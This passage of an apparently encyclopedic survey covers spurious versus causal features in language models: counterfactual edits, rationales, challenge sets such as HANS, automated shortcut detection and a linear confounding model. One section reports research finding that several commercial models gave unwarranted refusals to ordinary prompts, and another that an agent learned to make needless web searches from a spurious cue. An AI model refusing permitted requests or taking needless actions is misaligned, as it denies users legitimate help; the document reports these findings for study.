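# Human Guidance Toward Causal Features in Language Models: Rationales, Edits and Robustness to Distribution Shift

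## Causal features, spurious features and the forms of human guidance

Human guidance toward causal features is a family of methods for training language models, the neural networks that process and produce text. In ordinary supervised training, a person supplies an input, such as a film review, and the right answer, or label, such as "positive". With human guidance, the person also indicates why the label is right, for instance by marking the words that decide it or by rewriting the review until the label changes. Researchers turned to these methods because a model trained only on inputs and labels can give right answers for bad reasons, and such a model tends to fail when the data change.

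### What training on labels rewards

The usual training procedure, empirical risk minimisation, adjusts a model's parameters to minimise its average error on the training examples, regardless of the reasons for its predictions. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) observes that a model may use any correlation when accurate prediction is the only goal. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) goes further and argues that standard statistical learning has no concept that distinguishes spurious associations from genuine ones.

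In a hypothetical training set of horror and romance reviews, 80% of the horror reviews are negative and 80% of the romance reviews are positive. A rule that uses only genre, predicting "negative" for horror and "positive" for romance, is 80% accurate. A rule that uses only opinion words such as "gripping" and "dull" is 75% accurate, because it misclassifies some sarcastic and mixed reviews. The genre rule therefore has the lower training error. But on a website whose users love horror and are tired of romance, only 30% of the horror reviews are negative and only 30% of the romance reviews are positive. The genre rule's accuracy there falls to 30%, worse than chance, while the opinion rule's stays at 75%.

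A real model can use both cues at once, but this may not make its verdicts more accurate. If the two rules make their mistakes independently, they disagree on 35% of the training reviews, with genre right on 20% and opinion words right on 15%. The most accurate policy is then to side with genre in every conflict, which gives the same verdicts as the genre rule alone. Opinion words can change the model's confidence but not its answer. The genre cue is realistic enough, since Kaushik and colleagues found that classifiers trained on reviews from the film site IMDb were sensitive to mentions of genre.

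### Defining the two kinds of feature

Kaushik and colleagues define spuriousness in terms of intervention. A feature is spuriously correlated with a label if changing the feature would not affect whether the label applies. In a film review, genre is spurious in this sense, because changing the film from horror to romance while keeping the reviewer's verdict does not change the correct label. Changing an opinion word, such as replacing "dull" with "gripping", does change it.

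A causal feature is an aspect of the input that, if changed, would change the correct label. A spurious feature is an aspect of the input that predicts the label in the training data but does not itself determine it. Its link to the label can therefore break under distribution shift, which is a difference between the training data and the data on which people use the model.

According to Feder and colleagues, a spurious link between text and label arises only if some factor carries information about both, and its relationship to the label need not hold in general. Their example is a classifier that detects a diagnosis in patient records from several hospitals. The hospitals differ in house style and in how often they see the condition, so boilerplate and formatting come to predict the diagnosis, but these cues are useless at a new hospital. This is an example of confounding, in which a common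 cause produces both the cue and the label. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) studies confounding along with two other mechanisms: features that the label itself generates, and selection bias, where the way examples entered the dataset creates the link.

### Irrelevant features and necessary ones

Negation is harder to classify than genre. In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails, contradicts or is neutral toward the hypothesis. The crowd workers who wrote the standard training sets often produced a contradiction by negating the premise, so "not" and "never" predict the label "contradiction". Researchers therefore routinely list negation among the spurious features of this task. But suppose the premise is that a difference compounds to a large sum over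 time, and the hypothesis is that it "will not grow". Deleting "not" removes the contradiction, so negation is a causal feature here by the test of intervention. It is also spurious, because a model that predicts "contradiction" whenever "not" appears will still make mistakes on other examples.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, untangle this with two quantities from the theory of causation. Let X be a feature, C the rest of the text and Y the correct label, and write Y(X = x) for the label that the text would have had if somebody had set the feature to x. The probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) of the feature x for the label y, in the context c, are:

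PN = P( Y(X ≠ x) ≠ y | X = x, C = c, Y = y )

PS = P( Y(X = x) = y | X ≠ x, C = c, Y ≠ y )

The probability of necessity (PN) is how likely the label is to change when a feature is replaced with something else that fits the sentence, in a text that has both the feature and the label. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is how likely the label is to appear when the feature is added to a text that has neither. Averaging over contexts gives one value of each per feature. Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS, so a feature is spurious to the extent that it fails to produce the label on its own.

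Spurious features fall into two groups. Some are irrelevant, with low PN and low PS. For example, adding or removing a director's name in a film review does not change the sentiment. Others, such as negation in NLI, have high PN and low PS, so they are necessary but not sufficient. Word overlap between premise and hypothesis also belongs in this second group, though less obviously. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor". Replacing "actor" with "teacher" or "paid" with "liked" in the hypothesis removes the entailment, and only a near-synonym, such as "an actor" for "the actor", preserves it. Most replacements are not synonyms, so overlap has high PN for entailment. Its PS is low because many sentence pairs share all their words without entailment.

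A model should ignore an irrelevant feature completely, because the label never depends on it and any reliance on it can cause errors on other data. Even a perfect reader relies on a necessary feature, so the fault in a model that over-relies on "not" is that it leaves out other features, such as whatever "not" negates. Joshi and colleagues tested this distinction on RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, by erasing features from its internal representation step by step. Erasing a pair of exclamation marks, which they had planted in the training data as an irrelevant cue, had little effect on accuracy, while erasing word overlap caused a large drop. Grunenwald and colleagues report something similar for invariant risk minimisation, a method that favours predictive relations that stay stable across several data sources. The method rejected the shortcuts in their tests, but its penalty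 needed careful tuning when features had real meaning.

The distinction affects how complete a piece of guidance is. Telling a model to ignore the director is complete advice, while telling it to look at the word "not" is correct but omits most of what it has to learn, which is how negation combines with the surrounding text.

Read strictly, the definition makes a feature non-spurious only if the feature is sufficient in every context, which is true of almost nothing in language. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this and require only "high PS" in practice. Estimating either quantity also requires someone to read altered texts and relabel them. The definition is therefore more useful for thinking about features than for measuring them.

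### How researchers measure robustness

The most realistic test compares a model's accuracy in-domain, on fresh examples from the same source as the training data, with its accuracy out-of-domain, on data from another source. It is also the hardest test to interpret, because two sources differ in many ways at once. For example, Feder and colleagues note that "boring" may count more heavily against a book than against a kitchen appliance. A model can lose accuracy because of such a word even though the word does bear on the label, so a drop out-of-domain does not prove that the model relied on a spurious feature.

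Challenge sets test for a suspected shortcut more directly, using examples on which it gives the wrong answer. The best known is HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. It tests whether NLI models predict that a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words, any unbroken stretch of it, or any complete clause inside it. McCoy and colleagues had reason to suspect the word-overlap shortcut, because in MNLI, a large and widely used training set, they counted 2,158 examples that supported it and 261 that contradicted it. HANS has 30,000 examples generated from templates, and the shortcuts give the wrong answer on half of them. The four models they trained on MNLI all did well on its ordinary test set, but on that half of HANS their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, against 50% for guessing. BERT, the strongest of the four, got 0% on pairs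 that only swapped subject and object, such as a premise in which a judge calls a lawyer and a hypothesis in which the lawyer calls the judge.

Reliance on word overlap explains only part of this failure. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on MNLI and tested it on non-entailment pairs with high word overlap. It scored 56.2% on pairs from HANS and 93.6% on pairs from MNLI's own development data. HANS includes constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as the passive voice and adverbs like "probably". Its scores therefore reflect both reliance on overlap and unfamiliarity with these constructions, and the estimated size of the overlap problem depends on which test set is used.

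In a flipped test set, a spurious feature goes with the opposite label from the one it had in training. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes one built from restaurant reviews. The training data keep only positive reviews that mention ambiance and negative reviews that do not, and the 4,279 test cases reverse this pattern. A model that had learned only the ambiance rule would get every test case wrong. This is a harsher test than the invented website above, where the genre rule still scored 30%.

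Worst-group accuracy can be measured without a special test set by dividing the data by label and spurious feature, measuring accuracy in each group, and reporting the lowest figure. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) divided MNLI into six groups by its three labels and the presence or absence of negation words. The smallest group, entailment with negation, held 1,521 of 206,175 training examples. BERT scored 82.5% on average and 65.7% on its worst group, although it had fitted at least 99.9% of the training examples in every group. It had memorised the rare cases without learning anything general from them. When Sagawa and colleagues trained on the worst group's loss instead of the average loss and stopped early, worst-group accuracy rose to 77.7%, while average accuracy fell by about one point. Both the measurement and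 this training method require someone to identify the spurious feature first.

Adversarial insertions add distracting text without changing the right answer. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, appended one sentence to the paragraph that a question was about. One question asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The paragraph named John Elway, but a leading system switched its answer to Jeff Dean when the added sentence gave Dean's jersey number in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". Across sixteen systems, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the right answer, fell from 75% to 36%. People's scores fell by 3.4 points when they read a paragraph with one randomly chosen insertion.

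Jia and Liang's method is an invariance test in Feder and colleagues' classification. It changes something irrelevant and checks that the model's answer stays the same. Sensitivity tests make a minimal change that flips the correct label and check that the model's answer changes to match. Neither kind of test is enough alone, since a model that gave the same answer to every input would pass every invariance test.

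### Spurious features in current models

Work from 2025 and 2026 gives little evidence that larger models with better training avoid the reliance on spurious features seen in BERT and its contemporaries.

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, fine-tuned OLMo-2 models of 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on facts about people, places, organisations and creative works, with one fixed grammatical template for each kind of fact. Accuracy was 92% to 94% when facts appeared in their usual template, but fell to between 40% and 51% when the same facts appeared in a template from another kind. Replacing key words with their antonyms while keeping the usual template barely lowered accuracy. The largest model's accuracy fell the most when templates were exchanged. Template and kind of fact were perfectly correlated in this training set, whereas correlations in real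 data are usually weaker.

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, varied the strength of the spurious correlation. Post-training turns a model that only continues text into a useful assistant. They compared three post-training methods: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate good answers; direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of a better and a worse answer; and Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which uses answers marked as good or bad. Nine training sets carried a spurious pattern in either 10% or 90% of their examples. In total, they trained 162 models, using three sizes of Llama from 3 to 70 billion parameters.

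The results varied by task and method. The worst case was question answering about a document, with training data in which the preferred response was always "no answer". Raising the share of such data from 10% to 90% cut SFT's average accuracy from 46.5% to 10.8%, and the 70-billion-parameter model had the lowest accuracy, 7.0%. DPO's accuracy fell only from 30.9% to 28.4%. In arithmetic problems where correct solutions always contained certain common words, accuracy barely changed under any method, and SFT improved on another arithmetic set.

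The arithmetic result doesn't establish robustness, because a model could learn to put "number" into every solution without lowering its accuracy. Two of the three instruction-following sets are also uninformative, because most models scored close to zero at both levels.

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) examined correlations that nobody had planted. They wrote an automated search for prompts that trigger a normal behaviour in the wrong context, and ran it on leading models of the time, among them Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. For four of the six commercial models, all 75 prompts that the search returned led to unwarranted refusals, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 4.5. Because the search was designed to find failures, these rates don't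 describe ordinary use, but the failures mostly persisted when the prompts were rephrased.

Murray and colleagues could look for the causes of Tülu 3's behavior because its developers published its training data. The model tended to answer formally worded prompts with unrequested code. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses come from a single coding dataset. The model also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, apparently because about 250 training examples reject false claims of invention in the same wording. Retraining with fewer of those examples, or with added examples that accept true claims, provided causal evidence for this explanation, because the model then rejected fewer true claims. It still rejected over 90% of false ones.

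Agents, models that take actions such as searching the web or running code, can learn to act in response to a spurious feature. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers, on 500 factual questions that call for web search and 500 mathematics problems that call for Python. In one run, every factual question carried a tag that imitated a web-index record. They then gave the model school mathematics problems with and without the tag. Its web-search rate was 40.1% with the tag and 0.9% without it. Accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it, so checking only the answers would have missed nearly all of this change in behavior.

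Tags that suggested programming had no comparable effect when attached to the mathematics problems. Yang and colleagues attribute this to competence, because the model improved greatly at factual questions during training but hardly at all at mathematics, and so had no well-learned use of Python for a cue to attach to. The meaning of the tags also mattered, since programming tags attached to the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points. With another cue, an instruction about answer format, the shortcut was clear when at least 80% of the cued examples were paired with search and nearly absent at 70%. The exact threshold is unreliable because each condition had only one training run.

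The remedy in this study was to have a second language model judge whether each tool call was necessary, and to deduct half a point of reward from the agent for each one that was not. Needless searches fell to almost nothing, and accuracy held up. Although the added signal came from a machine, it resembled human guidance because it concerned the reason for an action as well as its result.

### Five forms of human guidance

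A model trained on labelled data from one source cannot distinguish spurious features from robust ones without outside information, as *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) shows for a simple linear case. The technical remedies need outside information too. The method of Sagawa and colleagues needs group labels, and invariant risk minimisation needs data from several sources. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) averages a model's predictions over versions of the input in which the shortcut takes different values, which requires knowing what the shortcut is.

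People can supply the missing information in five ways:

- In a counterfactual edit, a person rewrites a text as little as possible so that its correct label changes.
- In a highlight, a person marks the words in the input that justify the label.
- In a written explanation, a person states in free text why the label is right, and the model learns from the statement or learns to produce one like it.
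- In a judgement on internal features, a person inspects what parts of the trained network respond to and decides which of them have no business affecting the answer.
- In a reason for a preference, a person who compares two responses records why one is better, and the reason helps to train a reward model, whose scores then train another model.

Highlights and written explanations are both called rationales. Highlights are the older form, with experiments going back to 2007, and they are cheaper to collect than edits. Kaushik and colleagues still chose edits because it was less clear how to use highlights in a deep network, where features are not neatly separated.

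## Rewriting a text until its label changes

Turning a negative film review into a positive one with as few changes as possible requires finding the words that made it negative. Kaushik and colleagues used this in 2019 to learn which features were causal without asking anyone about them. They had crowd workers edit labelled texts until a different label applied, then trained models on the originals and edited versions together, a mixture called counterfactually augmented data.

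### The editors' task

The workers came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. For the sentiment half of the study, the researchers excluded the longest fifth of IMDb reviews to keep the job manageable, then selected 2,500 of the rest, half of them positive. They gave each review to two workers and asked them to revise it so that the opposite label applied, keep it coherent and make no unnecessary changes. The researchers read every revision over four weeks, rejected about 2%, and kept one revision per review at random. Neither revision was acceptable for 60 reviews, which left 2,440 pairs, with 1,707 for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing.

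Many edits only swapped opinion words, so that a "thoroughly captivating" thriller became a "thoroughly mind numbing" one. In subtler edits, one editor inserted "supposed to be" before "fantastic", and another kept "deep" and "realistic" but put them in quotation marks and added "who are they kidding?" Editors could also change a rating at the end of a review, for instance from 3 stars to 8.

The natural language inference texts came from SNLI, a set of about 570,000 sentence pairs whose premises describe everyday scenes. For each of the two labels a pair did not have, workers wrote one revision that changed only the hypothesis and one that changed only the premise, so every original pair gained four revised versions. For example, a premise about students in a lecture hall entails the hypothesis "Students are indoors", and changing the hypothesis to put the students on a soccer field makes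 it a contradiction. In a premise edit, a man in front of a grill became a man in front of a chair, which made it unclear whether he was outside. Three other workers then checked each label, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. The training set had 1,666 original pairs and 6,664 revised ones. *PairCFR* (2024), which reuses the collection, reports 9,064 revised pairs across the training, validation and test sets.

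Workers earned 65 cents for each revision and 15 cents for each label check. In pilot runs, revising a review took about five minutes, which works out to $7.80 an hour. The study cost $10,778.14, or roughly 94 cents for each revised text in the final data.

The two editors of a review rarely changed the same words. Kaushik and colleagues marked the positions where each editor had replaced or inserted something, then divided the number that both had changed by the number that either had changed. This overlap averaged 25.5%, falling from 41.6% for the shortest reviews to 16.2% for the longest. A long review can be reversed in many ways, so low overlap need not mean careless work. However, one revision shows only some of the words that could have changed the label, and the final data include only one revision per review.

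### Why pairing removes a spurious link

Suppose a training set has 100 horror reviews, of which 80 are negative and 20 positive. The editors rewrite the 80 as positive reviews and the 20 as negative ones, keeping them all about horror films. The originals and rewrites together include 100 negative and 100 positive horror reviews, so genre no longer predicts the label. The same happens to every other feature that the editors leave alone, and nobody has to know in advance which of those features are spurious.

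In the revised reviews alone, 80% of the horror reviews are positive. The link between genre and label is reversed from the original reviews, so each set can test whether a model trained on the other relies on that link. Kaushik and colleagues found that simple linear classifiers trained on either set alone gave large weights to words such as "romantic" on the positive side and "horror" and "script" on the negative side. Classifiers trained on both sets no longer treated these words as predictive. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues later gave a causal account of the effect in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*.

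The table shows the percentage of reviews that each of two neural models classified correctly. The Bi-LSTM, an older kind of network that processes a text word by word in both directions, was trained only on these reviews. BERT had already been trained on a large body of general text.

| Training reviews | Bi-LSTM, original test | Bi-LSTM, revised test | BERT, original test | BERT, revised test |
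|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 79.3 | 55.7 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,707 revised | 62.5 | 89.1 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both (3,414) | 81.5 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,414 original | 80.4 | 59.6 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 19,000 original | 86.3 | 68.0 | 93.2 | 88.3 |

The Bi-LSTM trained on original reviews lost almost 24 points on the revised reviews, which left it close to chance. Training on both kinds brought it to 92.0% on revised reviews and 81.7% on originals (the figure in the paper's introduction; the results table has 81.5%). Adding the same number of further originals instead improved accuracy on revised reviews far less, and training on 19,000 originals raised it only to 68.0%. BERT trained on originals lost just 5 points on the revised reviews. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that its pretraining had exposed it to text in which the spurious patterns did not hold.

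High scores on revised reviews are weak evidence of robustness when the training data include other revised reviews. A model might learn to recognise edited text and apply different rules to it. This was at least possible, since BERT could tell original from revised reviews with 77.3% accuracy. Reviews from other sites are a better test, because no one edited them. Compared with training on the same number of originals, training on originals and revisions combined raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. The Bi-LSTM gained 17 points on Amazon. Combined training did better in 14 of the 15 comparisons, which covered five kinds of model and three sources.

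BERT was much less resilient on sentence pairs. Fine-tuned on the 1,666 original pairs, it scored 72.2% on original test pairs, 59.5% on those with a revised hypothesis and 39.7% on those with a revised premise. Guessing would score about 33%. Training on all of SNLI raised accuracy to 90.4% on the original pairs but only to 54.3% on those with a revised premise.

A model can often label SNLI pairs correctly from the hypothesis alone. A Bi-LSTM that never saw the premises classified 69.0% of the original test pairs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 15.4%, well below chance, on pairs with revised premises, because editors had rewritten each premise to change the label while leaving the hypothesis the same. In the augmented training data, each original hypothesis appears with three premises and a different label for each, so the hypothesis alone doesn't predict the label. After training on all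 8,330 of these pairs, BERT reached 64.6% accuracy on revised premises, compared with 44.6% after training on the same number of original pairs. Its accuracy on original pairs was about four points lower with the augmented data.

### No gain on sentence pairs from another source

Kaushik and colleagues tested their NLI models on revised SNLI pairs but not on data from outside SNLI. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, ran an out-of-domain test on MNLI, which draws its premises from ten sources of text. They trained RoBERTa-base on the 8,330 augmented pairs, on five different samples of ordinary SNLI of the same size, and on the 1,666 original pairs that the editors had revised. They ran each condition 20 times with varied settings.

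Models trained on the augmented data did no better on MNLI than models trained on the same amount of ordinary SNLI data. They did better than models trained on the 1,666 originals alone, but Huang and colleagues suspect that this gain came from the more varied language in a larger training set. The augmented set was still less varied than the ordinary SNLI data, because a minimal edit repeats most of the original text. It contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary data and 21,500 in the originals.

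Models trained on the two large training sets again performed about equally well on most categories of specially built challenge examples, except negation. The negation examples append "and false is not true" to the hypothesis, which keeps its meaning but adds a word that models associate with contradiction. The augmented models did worse on these examples than models trained on ordinary data. They also did worse than models trained on the 1,666 originals, so adding 6,664 human edits had made RoBERTa less robust to this change.

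Huang and colleagues assume, based on earlier work, that editing an example takes about as long as writing a new one. If so, there is no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data. They still recommend edits for building test sets.

### Causal features that nobody edits

Pairing originals with their edits makes any feature the editors leave unchanged uninformative about the label, and this can include features that matter. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Nitish Joshi and He He formalise this with a linear model. The label y is +1 or −1, and the causal and spurious features scatter around yμ_c and yμ_s respectively. A model fitted to the original data gives weight to both. An ideal edit shifts the causal features by −2yμ_c, to the average of the opposite class, and leaves the spurious ones unchanged. In the combined data, the spurious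 features are then unrelated to the label, so the fitted model gives them no weight.

But suppose that the editors shift only some of the causal features. The others stay put while the label flips, just as the spurious features do, so the model gives them no weight either. The damage depends on a, the share of the causal signal (the squared length of μ_c) that belongs to the edited features. Joshi and He measure error as the average squared gap between a model's output and that of an ideal model, on test data where the spurious features are pure noise. If all variances are 1 and both signals have strength 1, the errors are:

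Without edits: 1/6

With incomplete edits: (1 − a) / (2(1 + a))

Incomplete edits are therefore worse than no edits when they cover less than half of the causal signal. Joshi and He give a higher threshold, 0.767, but their proof omits the correlation between the edited and unedited causal features, which exists because both depend on the label. Including this correlation lowers the threshold to one half.

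In a talk on this and related work, *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP*, He He (2022) gives an example with four sentences. The originals are "The book is good" (positive) and "The movie is boring" (negative). An editor changes them to "The book is not good" and "The movie is fascinating". A Naive Bayes classifier weights each word by how often it appears with each label. Trained on only the originals, it gives "book" a positive weight and "movie" a negative one. Adding the edits brings both weights to zero, as intended. It also brings the weight of "good" to zero, because the editor reversed the first sentence by inserting "not", which left "good" in both versions.

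To test whether real models behave this way, Joshi and He sorted the edits of Kaushik and colleagues into six types. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edited pairs of one type, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. The table shows accuracy on test pairs of three types, averaged over five runs.

| Training data | Words replaced | Words inserted | Negation changed |
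|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2 | 74.9 | 69.3 |
| Edits that replace words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 66.0 |
| Edits that insert words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 55.0 |
| Edits that replace phrases | 77.1 | 76.4 | 66.8 |

Training on insertions helped with insertions and deletions but hurt on the other four types, by as much as 14 points on negation, though that test had only 80 examples. Training on phrase replacements did better on unseen types, probably because the category is broad and overlaps with others. The harm also depended on the proportion of edits in the training data. When edits made up 10% of 7,000 training pairs, a model trained on insertions did about as well as the ordinary model on word replacement and negation, presumably because the ordinary examples kept it using the unedited features.

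With the total fixed at 1,400 examples, accuracy on MNLI rose as Joshi and He included more types of edit, and with all types present it exceeded the accuracy from ordinary SNLI data. Training set size explains the apparent contradiction with Huang and colleagues. The edits helped below about 2,000 examples, but beyond that ordinary data did better, because new ordinary examples kept adding new causal features while new edits mostly repeated familiar kinds of change. The effect also depended on the model. On MNLI, augmented and ordinary data were nearly level for BERT, at 60.2% and 59.7%, but for RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, augmented data did worse, at 70.0% against 73.8%. The large gains on sentiment were likewise for the Bi-LSTM, which had no pretraining.

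### Links that the edits strengthen

The loss on negation examples has a more specific cause. Pairing cancels the features that editors leave alone, but they use negation to change labels. A worker who has to produce a contradiction with a small change can insert "no", which Kaushik and colleagues list among the words most often inserted for that purpose. Among original pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis, 52% were contradictions. According to the figures in He's talk, adding the edits raised this to 66%. Among pairs where more than 90% of the hypothesis words also appeared in the premise, the share of entailments rose from 66% to 77%.

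Joshi and He confirmed that models learned the stronger link between negation words and contradiction. On MNLI pairs that contain a negation word but are not contradictions, accuracy was 55.7% after augmented training and 63.3% after training on the same number of ordinary pairs. On the "false is not true" examples, accuracy was 49.6% and 57.5%, respectively. The test for word overlap was less informative because both models scored below 10% on the HANS pairs where the overlap shortcut fails.

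Because negation and overlap are necessary but not sufficient features, editors are right to change them, but they change them in only one direction. He's talk lists other rewrites of "I love dogs" that would help, such as "I don't fear dogs", which contains a negation but which He labels as an entailment. A worker paid to make one quick edit has little reason to think of such a rewrite. Joshi and He propose having a language model generate varied edits by filling in different masked parts of a sentence, with people only labeling the results.

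### Language models as editors

Later researchers left more of the rewriting to language models. Jaimes (2025), *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, prompts a model to edit the premise minimally so that a given label holds, without changing the hypothesis. This is close to the instruction that Kaushik and colleagues gave their workers. *CoBA* (2025) drops the rule of minimal change and generates texts to counter several biases at once. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), a language model rewrites answers to be better or worse in one respect, as training data for reward models. Machine edits cost less than human ones but are not necessarily as good. *People Make Better Edits* (2023) compares the two on the detection of harmful language and concludes that human edits are better.

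Gebreegziabher, Ai and colleagues (2024) give the model more direction in *Leveraging Variation Theory in Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Optimized Active Learning*. Their program first finds patterns that labelled examples share, such as a synonym of "cheap" followed by a noun in reviews about price. GPT-4o then writes a sentence that keeps the pattern but belongs under a different label. This method keeps the words that could mislead a classifier and changes the text around them, whereas Kaushik and colleagues' editors changed the words that decided the label and left the rest.

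Between 86% and 98% of the generated sentences took on the intended label, by GPT-4o's own judgement. On Yelp reviews, however, only 45% lost their old label, perhaps because a sentence can be about both price and service. With fewer than 70 labelled examples, classifiers trained with these sentences performed up to twice as well as those whose training examples were chosen in other ways. The advantage shrank as more examples were labelled, much as it had for human edits.

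In *Which Spurious Correlations Impact Reasoning in NLI Models?*, Chan, Amini and El-Assady (2023) rely on a person to work out which patterns mislead a model. Their dashboard picks out SNLI pairs that are hard for the model and resemble other pairs with a different label. In one, a man "wearing only red pants" does a trick on a ladder, and the hypothesis is that he is wearing a black shirt. The model answers "neutral", as it would for most details that a premise omits, although "only" rules out a shirt. Once the user has identified such a pattern, GPT-3 suggests new pairs that follow it, and the user corrects and labels them. A model that other researchers had trained for robustness got only about 30% of a small set of these pairs right. A low score was to be expected because the users were looking for difficult cases. Chan and colleagues did not retrain a model to see whether the new pairs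 helped.

### UNMASK: shortcuts as rules that a program can check

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, August 2026) also automates the diagnosis. GPT-4o reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that might act as shortcuts, each written as a short Python expression that is true or false of any text. One rule is true when more than half the words in the shorter sentence of a pair also occur in the other. A program then applies the rules to 5,000 labelled MNLI pairs and keeps the rules whose link to a label holds in two separate portions of the data. Ten of the 625 proposed rules remained, including three versions of word overlap and several involving negation.

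A particular model may not rely on a link found in the data, so the next step is a counterfactual edit. The edit removes the suspected shortcut and preserves the label, the reverse of what Kaushik and colleagues asked for. GPT-4o rewrites the text, rerunning the rule confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second model, Qwen3-32B, labels the result without being given the expected label. The rule counts as a shortcut that the classifier uses if the classifier's probability for the label linked to the pattern falls by more than three points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

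BERT relied on nine of the ten rules and RoBERTa on six. Removing word overlap lowered the predicted probability of entailment by 11 to 15 points, depending on the version of the rule, and removing negation lowered the predicted probability of contradiction by 8. The rule with the strongest correlation in the data, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, failed the test on both models. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude from this that a strong correlation does not guarantee reliance. They may be right, but the test of this rule used only 27 texts, the average fall was 7.4 points, and they calculate that the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect that size.

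Their sample edit also shows a weakness in the check. In the original hypothesis, neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form because "no one knows" the style. In the edited version, the temples "cannot" take that form because the style "is unknown". The edit keeps the negation, but the negation rule counts it as removed because the rule's word list includes "can't" but not "cannot".

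The verified rules are then used to retrain the classifier. They divide the training data into groups by label and by whether the shortcut is present, so that a training method can balance the groups or discount the shortcuts' predictions. With the best method, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose by 12.58 points to 65.0%, but it was still right on only 19% of examples where the hypothesis was an unbroken string of words from the premise and did not follow from it. RoBERTa gained 4 points. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, BERT's worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%. An earlier study had reached 70.1% using groups labelled by hand. No retraining method was best on both tasks.

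Ravuru and Srivastava used the edited texts only to test the classifier, not to train it, citing Joshi and He's finding that edits can introduce new patterns.

One run on MNLI costs about $9.54 in model fees and needs no human annotation, but people still have to make several judgements. A graduate-level reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept their label; five of the six failures were NLI pairs. Someone also has to decide whether a verified rule describes a fault. On CivilComments, removing derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, cutting BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 67 points. Qwen still labelled the edited comments toxic, so BERT relied too heavily on these words, although a good toxicity classifier would still take insults into account.

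Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that rules of this kind also cannot express topic or style. All ten rules selected for IMDb concerned opinion words, so none covered genre, which Kaushik and colleagues' editors had neutralised without anyone naming it. BERT relied on none of the eight rules that Ravuru and Srivastava could test.

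## Why models lean on spurious features, and a test with noise

A model might use genre even when it can read words like "gripping" and "dull". In *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021), Kaushik and colleagues explain why, using a linear model small enough to solve by hand. In the simplest version, a spurious feature gets weight only when the learner measures the causal feature imperfectly. They also used the model to develop a test of whether the words that people mark behave like causal features.

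### A linear model with a hidden common cause

Suppose that a film's budget, z, affects two things in a review: how favourable the wording is, x1, and how much the review discusses special effects, x2. Only the wording determines the score, y, that a reader would give the review on a scale from negative to positive. Nobody records the budget. In equations:

z = u_z

x1 = b·z + u_1

x2 = c·z + u_2

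y = a·x1 + u_y

The u terms are independent Gaussian noise, and a, b and c are fixed numbers. A learner sees x1 and x2 and predicts y as β1·x1 + β2·x2, choosing the weights by least squares, which minimises the average squared error. With D = Var(x1)·Var(x2) − Cov(x1, x2)², the solution is:

β1 = [Var(x2)·Cov(x1, y) − Cov(x1, x2)·Cov(x2, y)] / D

β2 = [Var(x1)·Cov(x2, y) − Cov(x1, x2)·Cov(x1, y)] / D

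If a, b, c and the variance of every u term are 1, then x1 and x2 each have variance 2, their covariance is 1, and their covariances with y are 2 and 1. This gives D = 3, β1 = (4 − 1)/3 = 1 and β2 = (2 − 2)/3 = 0. Mentions of special effects correlate with the score, but the learner gives them zero weight because they don't improve the prediction once the wording is known.

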